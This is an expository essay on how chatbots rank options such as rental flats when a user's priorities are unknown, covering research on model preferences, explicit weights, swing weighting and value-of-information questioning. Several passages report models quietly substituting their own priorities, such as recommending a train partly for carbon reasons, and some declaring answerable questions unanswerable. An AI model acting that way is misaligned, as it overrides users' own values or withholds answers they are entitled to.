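A chatbot can also recommend a flat without applying any priorities. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two hotel rooms for a user, 240 times, with no information about that user. Several small models consistently chose whichever room came first. No sensible set of weights could explain their choices, and some implied a preference for higher prices.

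A weighted formula fitted the choices of three larger models much better. The researchers used each model's weights to calculate how much extra per night a feature was worth, and compared the results with those of an earlier study of people choosing rooms at a hotel in Hong Kong.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
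| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |
| Access to the hotel club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |

These models gave more weight to cancellation than people did, and less to the view. So a model can have weights that differ from those of the people it advises. But these weights may depend partly on the wording. When Reusens and colleagues removed a clause about the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access implied by Llama's choices fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

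Other research supports this mixed picture. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between investments were largely coherent, but the models often favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or position. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences across five contexts in which people might use the models. A model's ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed (the average correlation was 0.96), but the rate at which it traded money against human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. Weights are trading rates like this one, so a stable order of importance doesn't determine the recommendation, as with the renter who put quiet first but was better off in A.

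A model may not have a single ranking of priorities. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained inconsistent choices better than one utility function did. If so, a model that fills in missing priorities would be applying one of its several sets of priorities rather than a single set of its own.

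The fourth premise requires that weights, or something that serves the same function, produced the chatbot's recommendation. This is a stronger claim than that some set of weights fits the recommendation. If a chatbot recommends A, some set of weights makes A the best flat, but those weights would fit a coin toss that landed on A equally well, without explaining why the coin landed that way.

There is direct evidence that models sometimes add a priority that nobody gave them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Such a ranking is often not enough to answer the question. For example, two people with the same ranking could disagree about whether their first and fourth choices together are better than their second and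 third. In nearly all such cases, the models picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held one item and the other held 20. Only a few replies identified this as an assumption. The rule amounts to a strong priority, since it lets the top item outweigh everything else.

The models did not always fill in missing priorities with their own. On a different task, GPT-5.2 tended to conclude too early that two items could not be compared, even when the person's stated preferences implied an answer. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped some models recognise unanswerable questions, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option for some answerable ones.

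### When a chatbot declines to choose

The fourth premise doesn't apply when a chatbot hedges, because a chatbot that doesn't choose needs no weights. Current assistants appear to usually hedge on choices that depend on the user's values. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 20 such choices, including one between term and whole life insurance. When the model's memory contained only basic facts about the user, it picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. This figure excludes any replies that explained the trade-off and then recommended an option, so it doesn't show how often the models made a recommendation.

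A stored preference about style was enough to remove this restraint in some answers. When Cahyono added "Prefers short, simple answers" to the model's memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked an option without stating the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, compared with 15% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 10% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 3% for GPT-6 Luna. Asked whether a family with two young children should fly or take the train to Edinburgh, Gemini recommended the train, partly because it was "better for your carbon footprint". The added line gave no information about how much the family cared about carbon. The shorter answer left out the trade-off that would have let them apply their own priorities, and used the model's instead.

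A longer reply can avoid this, but it leaves the choice to the user. The fourth premise therefore holds for a definite recommendation based on reasons, but not for hedging or for a choice by position.

### Defaults that suit the user well enough

The fifth premise is only that the system's weights may differ from the user's, which is hard to deny. The important questions are how often they differ and how much users lose as a result. If nine in ten renters had the chatbot's weights from the table and the rest had the quiet-loving renter's, always recommending A would lead to an average loss of only 0.0135. Avoiding so small a loss might not justify asking every renter a long series of questions.

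A default that works well on average can still serve some people very badly. Chajewska and colleagues give the example of prenatal testing, where clinicians often used a single "universal" utility function for all patients, which led to a recommendation that every woman over 35 be tested. The tests then available carried a significant risk of miscarriage. In the researchers' model, the best decision depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so the uniform recommendation was unlikely to suit everyone. A default that is reasonable for choosing toothpaste may be unacceptable for a decision like this, even if it suits the same share of people.

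Relying on an adviser with different priorities can also make sense if the adviser knows more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares the benefit of better information with the harm from different values. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. She gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can see one of the values that the box doesn't hold. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, and he decides accordingly. Letting him decide would therefore give her an average of only 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

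An adviser with the wrong weights can still leave the user better off if it has access to better options. Suppose the quiet-loving renter has found only A, B and C, and the chatbot also has access to D. The renter would choose C alone, for 0.655. The chatbot would recommend D because of its low rent, and the renter would get 0.69. Herrmann and colleagues show that this reasoning supports delegating particular kinds of decision. Delegating every possible decision would require almost perfect agreement on values, because some choices would depend on exactly the values on which the user and the adviser differ.

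### Whose values a default should follow

Some people argue that defaults should follow ethical considerations as well as serve the user, because no default is neutral. When someone asked earlier versions of five assistants for a quick dinner idea, four suggested a dish with fish, shrimp or chicken, and the other listed several dishes, some with a vegetarian option. They think such answers already favour common habits and commercial interests over animals and the environment. They say developers should choose defaults more carefully, for instance by having assistants suggest plant-based meals or lower-emission travel, and should explain the defaults and make it easy to opt out. One version of this proposal would have models answer confidently where at least three quarters of the relevant ethicists agree and hedge where a smaller majority does.

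The prior-mean result can't settle this dispute, because it identifies the default that best serves users by their own standards. An ethical default counts harm to others even if the user gives it no weight. If a chatbot included commuting emissions when comparing the flats, it might recommend B to a renter who would be happiest in C. Supporters accept that this is paternalistic, but reply that a default based on popularity also favours some values over others.

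Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, takes a similar view of "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers overcome poor information and bias. These might also consider the harm a purchase does to other people, and nudge or even require consumers to do the same. He adds that consumers care about different things, which is a reason to preserve a high degree of freedom of choice. An opt-out preserves that freedom if people know there is something to opt out of.

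Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* is more pessimistic. It traces the traditional case for freedom of choice to the claim that people know best what is good for them. If an AI knows better, it can steer someone with personalised nudges while leaving them formally free to choose differently. The essay suggests that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. A defence of autonomy that rests only on people knowing themselves best would weaken as the AI improved. To avoid this, it would need to hold that making one's own choices matters even when someone else could choose better.

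Some evidence suggests that people want this control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 45 everyday and work tasks, found that participants were often willing to let AI do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. However, according to New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, Sunstein argues that requiring active choice is itself paternalistic, since people sometimes prefer to hand a decision over, as they do with satellite navigation.

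Opting out may also be difficult, because users who mistake a default for their own opinion have no reason to change it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped create AI agents meant to represent their preferences. They endorsed the agents' views as their own even where the views were expressed in clearly different ways, although training data and developers' decisions had also guided the agents. This problem applies equally to popular and ethical defaults, but it matters more when a developer has deliberately chosen a default that many users would reject.

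The case for an ethical default is strongest where a choice clearly affects others, and it is little help in deciding how much rent a person should pay for quiet. Even when others are affected, a chatbot could follow the example of Forethought's model reply to the senator's aide by recommending C based on the renter's priorities and separately mentioning that B would mean lower emissions. The renter would then learn about the harm without the ranking including someone else's judgment of how much it matters.

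### Why priorities need not be explicit

If different plausible weights favour different flats and a chatbot recommends one for a reason, its recommendation must depend on some set of priorities. These might come from the renter's words or past choices, a guess based on the renter's income, the average priorities of other renters, or a developer's decision about what to promote. A chatbot can avoid using any priorities by picking the first flat on the list, but then the renter's needs have no influence on the answer.

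The priorities still don't have to be explicit. A friend who knows the renter well can recommend C without assigning a number to quiet. A language model might do the same from a good description of the renter, and a renter who receives a conditional answer can apply priorities that the chatbot never learns. Writing priorities down therefore has to be justified by what it adds. If the chatbot had shown the renter its weights of 0.5 on rent and 0.2 on quiet, the renter could have corrected them before taking the wrong flat.

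## What an explicit preference model is and how it ranks options

A preference model is explicit only if it is separate from the conversation transcript, the user can read and correct it, and the system uses it to rank the options. The last condition matters because a chatbot could show the renter its weights, accept a correction, and then recommend the same flat for reasons unrelated to the weights. Someone can test this condition by changing an entry and checking the new recommendation. If a system uses weights of 0.5 on rent, 0.3 on the commute and 0.2 on quiet, swapping the rent and quiet weights will change its recommendation from A to C.

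### Borderline cases

| What the system keeps | Can the renter read and correct it? | Does it determine the ranking? | Explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile: "cares a lot about quiet" | Yes | Only if the language model follows it | Depends on the model |
| Saved memory: "works at the hospital" | Usually | Unpredictably | Rarely |
| Hidden vector: thousands of unnamed numbers | No | Yes | No |
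| List of filters: "rent under £1,400" | Yes | It removes flats but doesn't order the rest | Yes, but incomplete |
| Weights: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written profile is the hardest to classify. The untrained Gemma hardly improved when Qiu and colleagues put good estimates of a user's preferences into its prompt, so a profile would have had little effect on that model. A stronger model may follow one closely. Saved memory, the notes that some chatbots keep between conversations, mostly holds facts about the user's situation, not their priorities.

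A formula can fail the last condition too. *Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts how people travel between Swiss cities and whether they get vaccinated. A language model proposes utility formulas for each demographic group, and the system keeps the one that best fits the group's choices. It then writes a description of each person and revises it to fit that person's choices. A language model uses the formula and the description to make the final prediction. The system beat the strongest alternative by at least 6.5% on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses. Removing either stage cut performance by at least 18%, so the formula contributes, but someone who read it still couldn't work out what the system would predict, because the language model makes the final prediction.

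*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) divides decisions more clearly between a formula and a language model. In one version, the method scores the options with a weighted sum fitted to a person's past comparisons and picks the higher-scoring one if it leads by more than 0.1. Closer cases go to a language model, which also receives the person's explanations and may depart from the formula if they point to an exception.

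### Four forms of preference model

A hard constraint, such as a maximum rent of £1,400, rules out a flat at £1,405 however quiet it is. That suits someone who can't pay more, but not someone who meant £1,400 as a rough guide. A weighted sum would let the flat's quietness make up for the extra £5. The two methods are easy to combine. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which covers ways to choose between options when objectives conflict, suggests setting minimum levels to screen out options before scoring the rest.

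A third form infers utilities from choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use when they train chatbots on human ratings, applies the logit formula from the shopping experiments to a choice between two options, a and b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

If we multiply the quiet-loving renter's scores of 0.655 for C and 0.52 for A by ten and use the results as utilities, the renter would choose C over A about 79% of the time. The model assumes that a person has stable utilities and makes random errors around them.

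Choices alone often don't reveal which feature mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, presumably for its small classes and not because it comes first alphabetically. Representing each option as 4,096 unnamed numbers offers a model no common-sense basis for ruling out the alphabetical explanation, and nobody can read the model's weights to check which explanation it learned.

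Their method turns such a hidden vector into something closer to an explicit model. For many pairs of options, a language model lists reasons for choosing each one, condenses the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as the emotional depth of a film, and compares the options on each dimension. The method then finds the direction in the hidden vector that matches each dimension. After a choice, the user sees statements about what they seem to like and can remove or change them. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the model predicted later choices better when restricted to these dimensions than when restricted to random directions. The participants' edits could raise accuracy further, and people preferred the resulting profiles.

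The last form is the probability distribution over utility functions that Chajewska and colleagues used. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses it to match people with language models, and updates the distribution each time someone picks the better of two replies. For the flats, a system might put a 70% probability on the quiet-loving renter's weights and 30% on the rent-heavy ones. C then has the highest expected score, 0.597 against 0.556 for A and 0.55 for B. The distribution also shows how likely the system is to be wrong, which helps it decide whether to ask another question. However, a distribution is harder to read and correct than three numbers.

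### When a weighted sum is the wrong formula

With three or more attributes, a weighted sum can reproduce a person's ranking if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the rate at which the person would trade some attributes against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, cite the economist Gérard Debreu and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa for this result.

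The renter who would commute only from a noisy flat doesn't meet this condition. They might pay £150 a month to cut ten minutes from the commute if the flat is noisy, but only £30 if it is quiet, so no single weight on the commute can represent both. In practice, this problem shows up when a person won't compare two attributes because "it depends" on a third. The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore that reply, and recommends changing the attributes before trying a more complicated formula. Here, weekly hours of travel could replace commute length, since they already reflect how often the renter would travel to work.

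Even when a suitable weighted sum exists, an analyst who asks natural questions can arrive at the wrong one. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length and by a term for spending. Asked which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. But the additive formula that reproduces their ranking uses logarithms, which put the halfway point at 0.447. To find that point, the analyst would have to ask for the level at which the person would give up the same number of years to rise from 0.2 to that level as to rise from there to 1, and this is very hard to answer. Using 0.6 instead could rank some options incorrectly. Rating a rent of £1,250 at 0.5 because it is midway between £1,000 and £1,500 carries the same risk, although the error is probably small over that range.

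### Swing weighting the three flats

A weight means little until the ends of its scale are defined. Suppose a rent rating of 0 means £1,500 a month and 1 means £1,000, a commute rating of 0 means 60 minutes and 1 means 10, and a quiet rating of 0 means constant traffic noise and 1 means near silence. On these scales, A costs £1,050 a month and is 45 minutes from work, B costs £1,300 and is 15 minutes away, and C costs £1,350 and is 40 minutes away.

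Asking people how important rent, the commute and quiet are can produce misleading weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK government's guide to appraising spending, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is highly important to the family, but it should have little weight in their choice if all the cars are about equally safe.

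Swing weighting avoids this by asking about improvements of a definite size. The renter imagines a flat with the worst level of every attribute: £1,500 a month, an hour from work and constant traffic noise. They then say which attribute they would most like to move from worst to best. They choose quiet, so that improvement gets 100 points. They rate the improvements in commute and rent relative to it, at 60 and 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 on quiet, 0.3 on the commute and 0.2 on rent. Ranking the improvements before rating them helps, because people tend to give more repeatable answers about order than about strength.

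With these weights, which are the quiet-loving renter's, C comes first with 0.655, ahead of B with 0.55 and A with 0.52. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero points are arbitrary. It would therefore be wrong to call C 26% better than A. The weights also imply prices that the renter can check. Ten minutes less travel adds 0.06 to a flat's score, the same as £150 off the monthly rent. C is quieter than A, which adds 0.225 to its score, equivalent to about £560 a month. If the renter finds that figure absurd, they know before signing a lease that the weights are wrong.

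The next step is to see how much the weights could change without changing the recommendation. If the weight on the commute stays at 0.3 and the weight on rent is r, the weight on quiet is 0.7 − r. A then scores 0.44 + 0.4r and C scores 0.785 − 0.65r, while B stays at 0.55. A and C tie when r is 0.345 / 1.05, or about 0.33.

| Weight on rent | Weight on quiet | A | B | C | Best flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
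| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.520 | 0.550 | 0.655 | C |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.550 | 0.590 | C |
| 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.572 | 0.550 | 0.571 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.525 | A |

A overtakes C while quiet still has the larger weight. The result is easier to judge in the renter's own points. With quiet at 100 and the commute at 60, A would win only if the renter rated the improvement in rent above 85 instead of 40. With rent at 40, B would win only if the renter rated the commute above 102. Few people could be sure that their 40 shouldn't have been 45, but an error of more than 45 points is less likely. The facts should be tested the same way. B would beat C if C's rating for quiet fell from 0.95 to below 0.74.

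The chatbot can now say, "I recommend C. It costs £300 a month more than A and is 25 minutes further from work than B, but you rated quiet well above both rent and commute. If saving £500 a month would be worth almost as much to you as going from constant traffic to near silence, I'd recommend A instead. I suggest visiting C at night first, because my recommendation depends on its being quiet." This recommendation is as specific as "take A" was, and the renter stated or can check each reason for it.

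### Weights written by a language model

Many people would rather describe what they want than rate improvements. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents LISTEN, a system for choosing from long lists. Its utility algorithm uses a language model to turn a person's description into weights.

1. The user describes their priorities in ordinary language.
2. The language model reads the description and the definitions of the attributes, and proposes a weight for each numerical attribute.
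3. A program rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, calculates the weighted sum for every option and picks the highest.
4. The language model sees the description, its current weights and the full details of the winning option in their original units, including text that the formula ignores. It criticises the option and proposes new weights.
5. The program scores every option again. The last two steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the algorithm returns the final weights and the winning option.

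With the flats, the language model might raise the weight on rent in step 4 because C's rent of £1,350 seems too high for someone who mentioned a tight budget. Showing the model a real option partly makes up for a weakness in step 2, where it sets weights from descriptions and definitions alone, much like the people who rate importance by name.

For comparison, Jovine and colleagues built a tournament that uses no formula. The language model picks a winner from each of several random batches, then picks one of the winners. They also tested random choice, an equally weighted average of the numerical attributes, a language model that ranked everything in one call, and a person who ranked the options a second time. For each task, one experienced person wrote the description and ranked some of the options. The higher a method's choice stood in that ranking, the better the method scored.

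The utility algorithm did best on the largest task, choosing among 4,938 timetables for university exams. It began no better than random choice and improved over 25 rounds. It also did well on headphones and on one flight search, but did poorly on two other flight searches, where the tournament did best. In those two searches, the utility algorithm found flights that scored well on a weighted sum fitted to the expert's ranking, but the expert hadn't ranked those flights among the best. This suggests that the problem was more in the formula than in the search. The tournament beat random choice and the equally weighted average more consistently across tasks, but it doesn't produce weights that the user can inspect.

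The researchers tested one possible cause by adding a strict budget and required features to the headphones description. The utility algorithm got clearly worse, while the tournament did not. A weighted sum can't represent a threshold, so a system for flats should apply such limits as filters first. Jovine and colleagues also propose using concordance to predict when the utility algorithm will work. Concordance is the share of 1,000 random weightings under which the expert's favourite comes first. It fell from about 0.23 to 0.05 when they added the strict requirements. But concordance will also tend to be low when there are thousands of options, since each can be best under only a few weightings. This may explain why the algorithm succeeded on the exam timetables despite their having the lowest concordance of all.

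The weights in LISTEN are readable and determine the ranking, but the user doesn't correct them during the process. The language model could therefore apply its own defaults when it interprets the user's description. Removing the description made the results much worse for headphones, so the algorithm was clearly using what the person wrote in that case. Removing it made little difference for exams, where the definitions already imply most of the goals.

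### A formula in the prompt

*UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) keeps the formula but has the language model do the scoring as well. The prompt defines each objective in measurable terms and instructs the model to list candidates, estimate how well each one meets every objective, use a given formula to combine the estimates, and return the best candidate.

The designer treats an objective as a gate if failing it completely would rule an option out, and as a quality term otherwise. The formula multiplies the product of the gates by the sum of the quality terms, so completely failing one gate makes the whole score zero. The choice of formula also reflects the designer's priorities. With equal weights, adding the three flats' ratings produces a tie between A and B, while multiplying them puts B first with 0.144, ahead of A with 0.135 and C with 0.114, because B has no rating below 0.4. Weights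 that multiply the ratings don't affect the ranking in a pure product, because they scale every option's score by the same constant.

Marom tested the method on 20 people's film ratings. Each model received a person's first 100 ratings and recommended ten of the next 50 films that person had watched. A recommendation counted as correct if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the person had rated it at least 4 out of 5. The formula multiplied the expected rating by the probability of each genre.

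| Model | Correct with a plain request | With a stricter request | With the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 45% | 50% |

The formula consistently improved on both requests, but their ambiguous wording gave it an advantage. The plain request said the user was in the mood for comedy and romance films, and the stricter one ruled out anything outside those genres. Either could mean films of one genre or the other. Multiplying the two probabilities makes clear that a film should be both, but asking for "films that are both comedies and romances" might have achieved some of the same gain. The method also relies on the model for both the estimates and the arithmetic, whereas in LISTEN a program does the arithmetic.

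### Consistency across lists

Another advantage of a ranking program over asking a language model to choose is that the program stays consistent when the list changes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested four small open models for this consistency on film recommendations.

| Axiom | What it requires | How often the models broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 5–13% |
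| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding or removing C doesn't change the order of A and B | 30–59% |
| Contraction (Sen's alpha) | The choice from a long list is still the choice from any shorter list that includes it | 37–65% |
| Expansion (Sen's beta) | If A and B tie on a short list, a longer list can't make only one of them a top choice | 4–6% |

A fixed utility function satisfies all four because each flat's score depends only on that flat. If C scores higher than B and B scores higher than A, then C scores higher than A. Adding another flat doesn't change the scores of A and B, so they keep their order. The highest-scoring flat on a long list also scores highest on any shorter list that includes it, and two equal scores remain equal. When choices involve chance, as in the Bradley–Terry model, independence applies to the odds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*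 defines it as the odds between two options staying the same when other options change.

This guarantee no longer holds if the scales depend on the list. Suppose a program weights all attributes equally and, like LISTEN, rescales each one so that the worst flat on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. Among the original three flats, A beats B by 0.394 to 0.389. Now add a flat E, rated 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for the commute and 0 for quiet. A is at least as good as E on every attribute, so nobody should take E. But E stretches the scale for quiet, which shrinks A's advantage over B on that attribute, and B now wins by 0.529 to 0.509. Fixed scales prevent this, and so does asking for new swing weights whenever the range changes.

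Larger and newer models are more consistent, at least when they compare two options at a time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to each of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, using the models' own preferences about subjects such as animals and countries. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. Upadhyay's models also did fairly well on transitivity but much worse on the two axioms that involve changing the list of options, so the newer result doesn't show that models now stay consistent when the list changes.

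Developers can make a language model's choices consistent by turning many comparisons into one set of scores. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment*, tried this for a car assistant that decides which of 40 belongings matters most in a situation, such as an umbrella when rain is forecast. The method asks the model about every pair in both orders, then gives each object one point for every other object it beats and half a point for every tie. From any list of these objects, the assistant picks the one with the most points. For GPT-4, the scores matched 85% of a model user's strict preferences, compared with 80% for its raw answers. For the much weaker Llama 2, the figure rose from 21% to 68%.

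A second method treated all objects caught in a cycle of preferences as equal. With GPT-4, it preserved only 14% of the strict preferences because it put nearly everything into about two groups, but it did best on a measure that also penalised separating objects the user considered equal. To rank 40 objects consistently, either method needs 1,560 questions for each situation, while a weighted sum needs one calculation per object.

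Consistent choices also imply that some utility function exists. For purchases within a budget, for example, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that some utility function accounts for a set of choices if and only if the choices satisfy a particular consistency axiom. A developer could therefore test whether a model chooses consistently by giving it invented choices, without anyone labelling the right answers. But Andrews stresses that the utility function behind consistent choices could still be a terrible one. For instance, a chatbot that always recommended the noisiest flat would satisfy all four axioms in the table.

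## How questions build a preference model

A consistent formula still recommends the wrong flat if its weights are wrong, and the renter is the best source for them. Swing weighting collects all the weights before ranking the flats. That works for three attributes, but answering questions about thirty would exhaust most people, and many of their answers wouldn't change which flat comes first. A system can instead start with a rough estimate of the renter's weights, ask the question that should improve the recommendation most, update the estimate, and repeat until another question isn't worth the renter's effort.

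### Updating a belief about the weights

Suppose a system has narrowed the renter's weights on rent, commute and quiet to two possibilities. It gives the rent-heavy weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) a probability of 0.7, perhaps because most past renters had them, and the quiet-heavy weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) a probability of 0.3. Option A has an expected score of 0.604, ahead of B with 0.55 and C with 0.519, so the system should recommend A if it asks no questions.

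Instead it asks, "Would you rather have A or C?" To learn from the answer, it needs to know how likely each kind of renter is to say "C". The logistic response model gives this probability for a renter with weights w:

P("C" | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (U_w(C) − U_w(A))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a steepness parameter, k, that sets how reliably people choose the option they score higher. If k is 0, they answer at random. If k is 10, a renter who gives rent the most weight and scores A 0.18 above C would choose C about 14% of the time. A renter who loves quiet and scores C 0.135 above A would choose C about 79% of the time.

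Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the original belief:

P(w | "C") = P("C" | w) P(w) / Σ P("C" | w′) P(w′)

The overall chance of hearing "C" is 0.7 × 0.142 + 0.3 × 0.794, or about 0.338. Quiet-loving renters account for 0.238 of that, so the answer "C" raises the probability that this renter has the quiet-loving weights from 0.3 to about 0.71. C now has the best expected score, 0.598 against 0.555 for A. If the renter says "A" instead, that probability falls to 0.09, and A's expected score rises to 0.629.

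The result depends on the steepness, k, which is an assumption about how carefully people answer. If k were 5, an answer of "C" would raise the probability of the quiet-loving weights only to about 0.50, and A would stay ahead. At the other extreme, the Bayesian assistant in the flight experiments treated every choice as free of error, which suited simulated users but not real people.

### What a question is worth

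The value of information is the amount by which a question should improve the recommendation, averaged over the possible answers:

VOI(q) = Σ P(answer) × max E[U(x) | answer] − max E[U(x)]

The maximum in the first term is the expected score of the best flat after the renter answers, and the maximum in the second is the expected score of the best flat before the question. If the renter says "A", the system recommends A as it would have anyway, so all the gain comes from the answer "C". That answer has a probability of 0.338 and leads to a flat with an expected score 0.042 higher, so the question is worth about 0.014. On the rent scale used for swing weighting, this equals about £14 off the monthly rent for a renter who gives most weight to rent and £36 for one who gives most weight to quiet. Knowing the renter's weights for certain would be worth 0.0405, so one imperfect answer provides about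 a third of the possible gain.

A question can reduce uncertainty and still be worth nothing. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The three possible comparisons between the flats differ as follows.

| Question | Expected reduction in uncertainty | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.05 bits | 0 |
| B or C? | 0.13 bits | 0 |
| A or C? | 0.29 bits | 0.014 |

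The system recommends C over A only when the probability of the quiet-loving weights exceeds four sevenths, or about 0.57. An answer of "B" to the first question raises that probability to 0.46, and an answer of "C" to the second raises it to 0.52. Either answer gives the system information about the renter, but it would still recommend A.

Both measures rank "A or C?" first here, but they can disagree. Suppose the renter is equally likely to want a garden or not to care, and none of the flats has one. Asking about gardens would remove a full bit of uncertainty, more than any question in the table, but the answer wouldn't help the renter choose a flat. A system that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty would still ask this one first.

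### From prenatal tests to the cost of asking

Chajewska and colleagues introduced this way of choosing questions in 2000, applying an idea that the decision theorist R. A. Howard had published in 1966. Their system advised on prenatal tests by asking about hypothetical gambles. A woman would say whether she preferred a given outcome for certain or a gamble with some probability of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The traditional method repeats this question with different probabilities until she finds the two equally good, then moves to the next outcome. The new system could switch outcomes after each answer, choosing the question with the highest value of information.

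It also didn't have to search every possible probability. If a person's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question always falls at a point where two courses of action are equally good. For the flats, if the weight on the commute stays at 0.3, A and C tie when the weight on rent is about 0.33. The most useful question is therefore whether the renter's weight on rent is above or below 0.33, which a truthful choice between A and C would show. Asking whether it is above or below 0.6 is less useful, because A is best on both sides of 0.6.

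Such questions may also be easier to answer. People make the most mistakes when two options seem almost equally good, and the traditional method deliberately steers them toward such choices. The system's questions were usually far from close calls. A question set at the point where the recommendation changes is a close call only for someone whose priorities lie near that point.

Craig Boutilier's 2002 paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, allowed for mistakes in users' answers, with a 3% error rate in its experiments. Chajewska and colleagues had treated each answer as certainly true. Boutilier also added a penalty for each question to represent the time and mental effort of answering it, so a question is worth asking only if its value exceeds its penalty.

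He objected mainly to valuing questions one at a time. In the table, "A or B?" and "B or C?" are each worth nothing alone. But if the renter answers "B" to the first and "C" to the second, the probability of the quiet-loving weights rises to 0.69 and C becomes the best recommendation, so the two questions together are worth about 0.007. If "A or C?" were unavailable, a system that looks only one question ahead would miss this combined value.

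Boutilier gives a more extreme example. A user loves one pair of neighbouring outcomes out of six possible pairs, but the system doesn't know which. It can gamble on any pair or choose a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. One answer can narrow the six pairs to two, but the best gamble is then worth about 0.725, less than the safe outcome. A system that values each question on its own therefore asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome, although a short series of questions could find the right pair, worth about 0.95.

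Planning a whole series of questions takes far more computation than choosing one at a time. Boutilier did most of it in advance, so choosing the next question took only hundredths of a second. This required crude approximations, and the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

These methods need a probability for each set of weights, which a new service may not have. Wang and Boutilier use minimax regret instead. For each option, the system calculates the most the user could lose by choosing it over the best option, under any weights that are still possible. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum loss and asks questions to reduce that loss. For the two sets of weights above, the maximum loss is 0.135 with A, 0.105 with B and 0.18 with C. The system would recommend B, even though it is not the best option for either kind of renter.

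### Letting a language model ask what it likes

All these calculations require attributes and questions listed in advance, but a language model can work without either list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version, which they call GATE (generative active task elicitation). They told GPT-4 to ask whatever would be most informative, then gave it the transcript and had it predict the person's answers to new cases.

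The 388 participants each did one of three tasks: choosing online articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which strings of text look like valid email addresses. They had five minutes to convey their views. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for them to judge. Other participants described their preferences in writing without being asked any questions. For the article task, two more groups labelled real examples, picked either at random or for variety. Each group had about 20 to 30 people.

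The score was the increase in the probability that GPT-4 gave to a person's actual answers, with credit for learning quickly. On articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than written descriptions and both kinds of labelling. They also did better than written descriptions on email addresses, and about equally well on stealing bread. The differences were less clear in the predictions made after the full five minutes. Li and colleagues conclude that questions from GPT-4 lead to good predictions sooner but add little after that.

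The written descriptions were less complete than their writers thought. People who described their taste in articles rated their coverage of what mattered at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A question about a specific case could have revealed this gap before the test.

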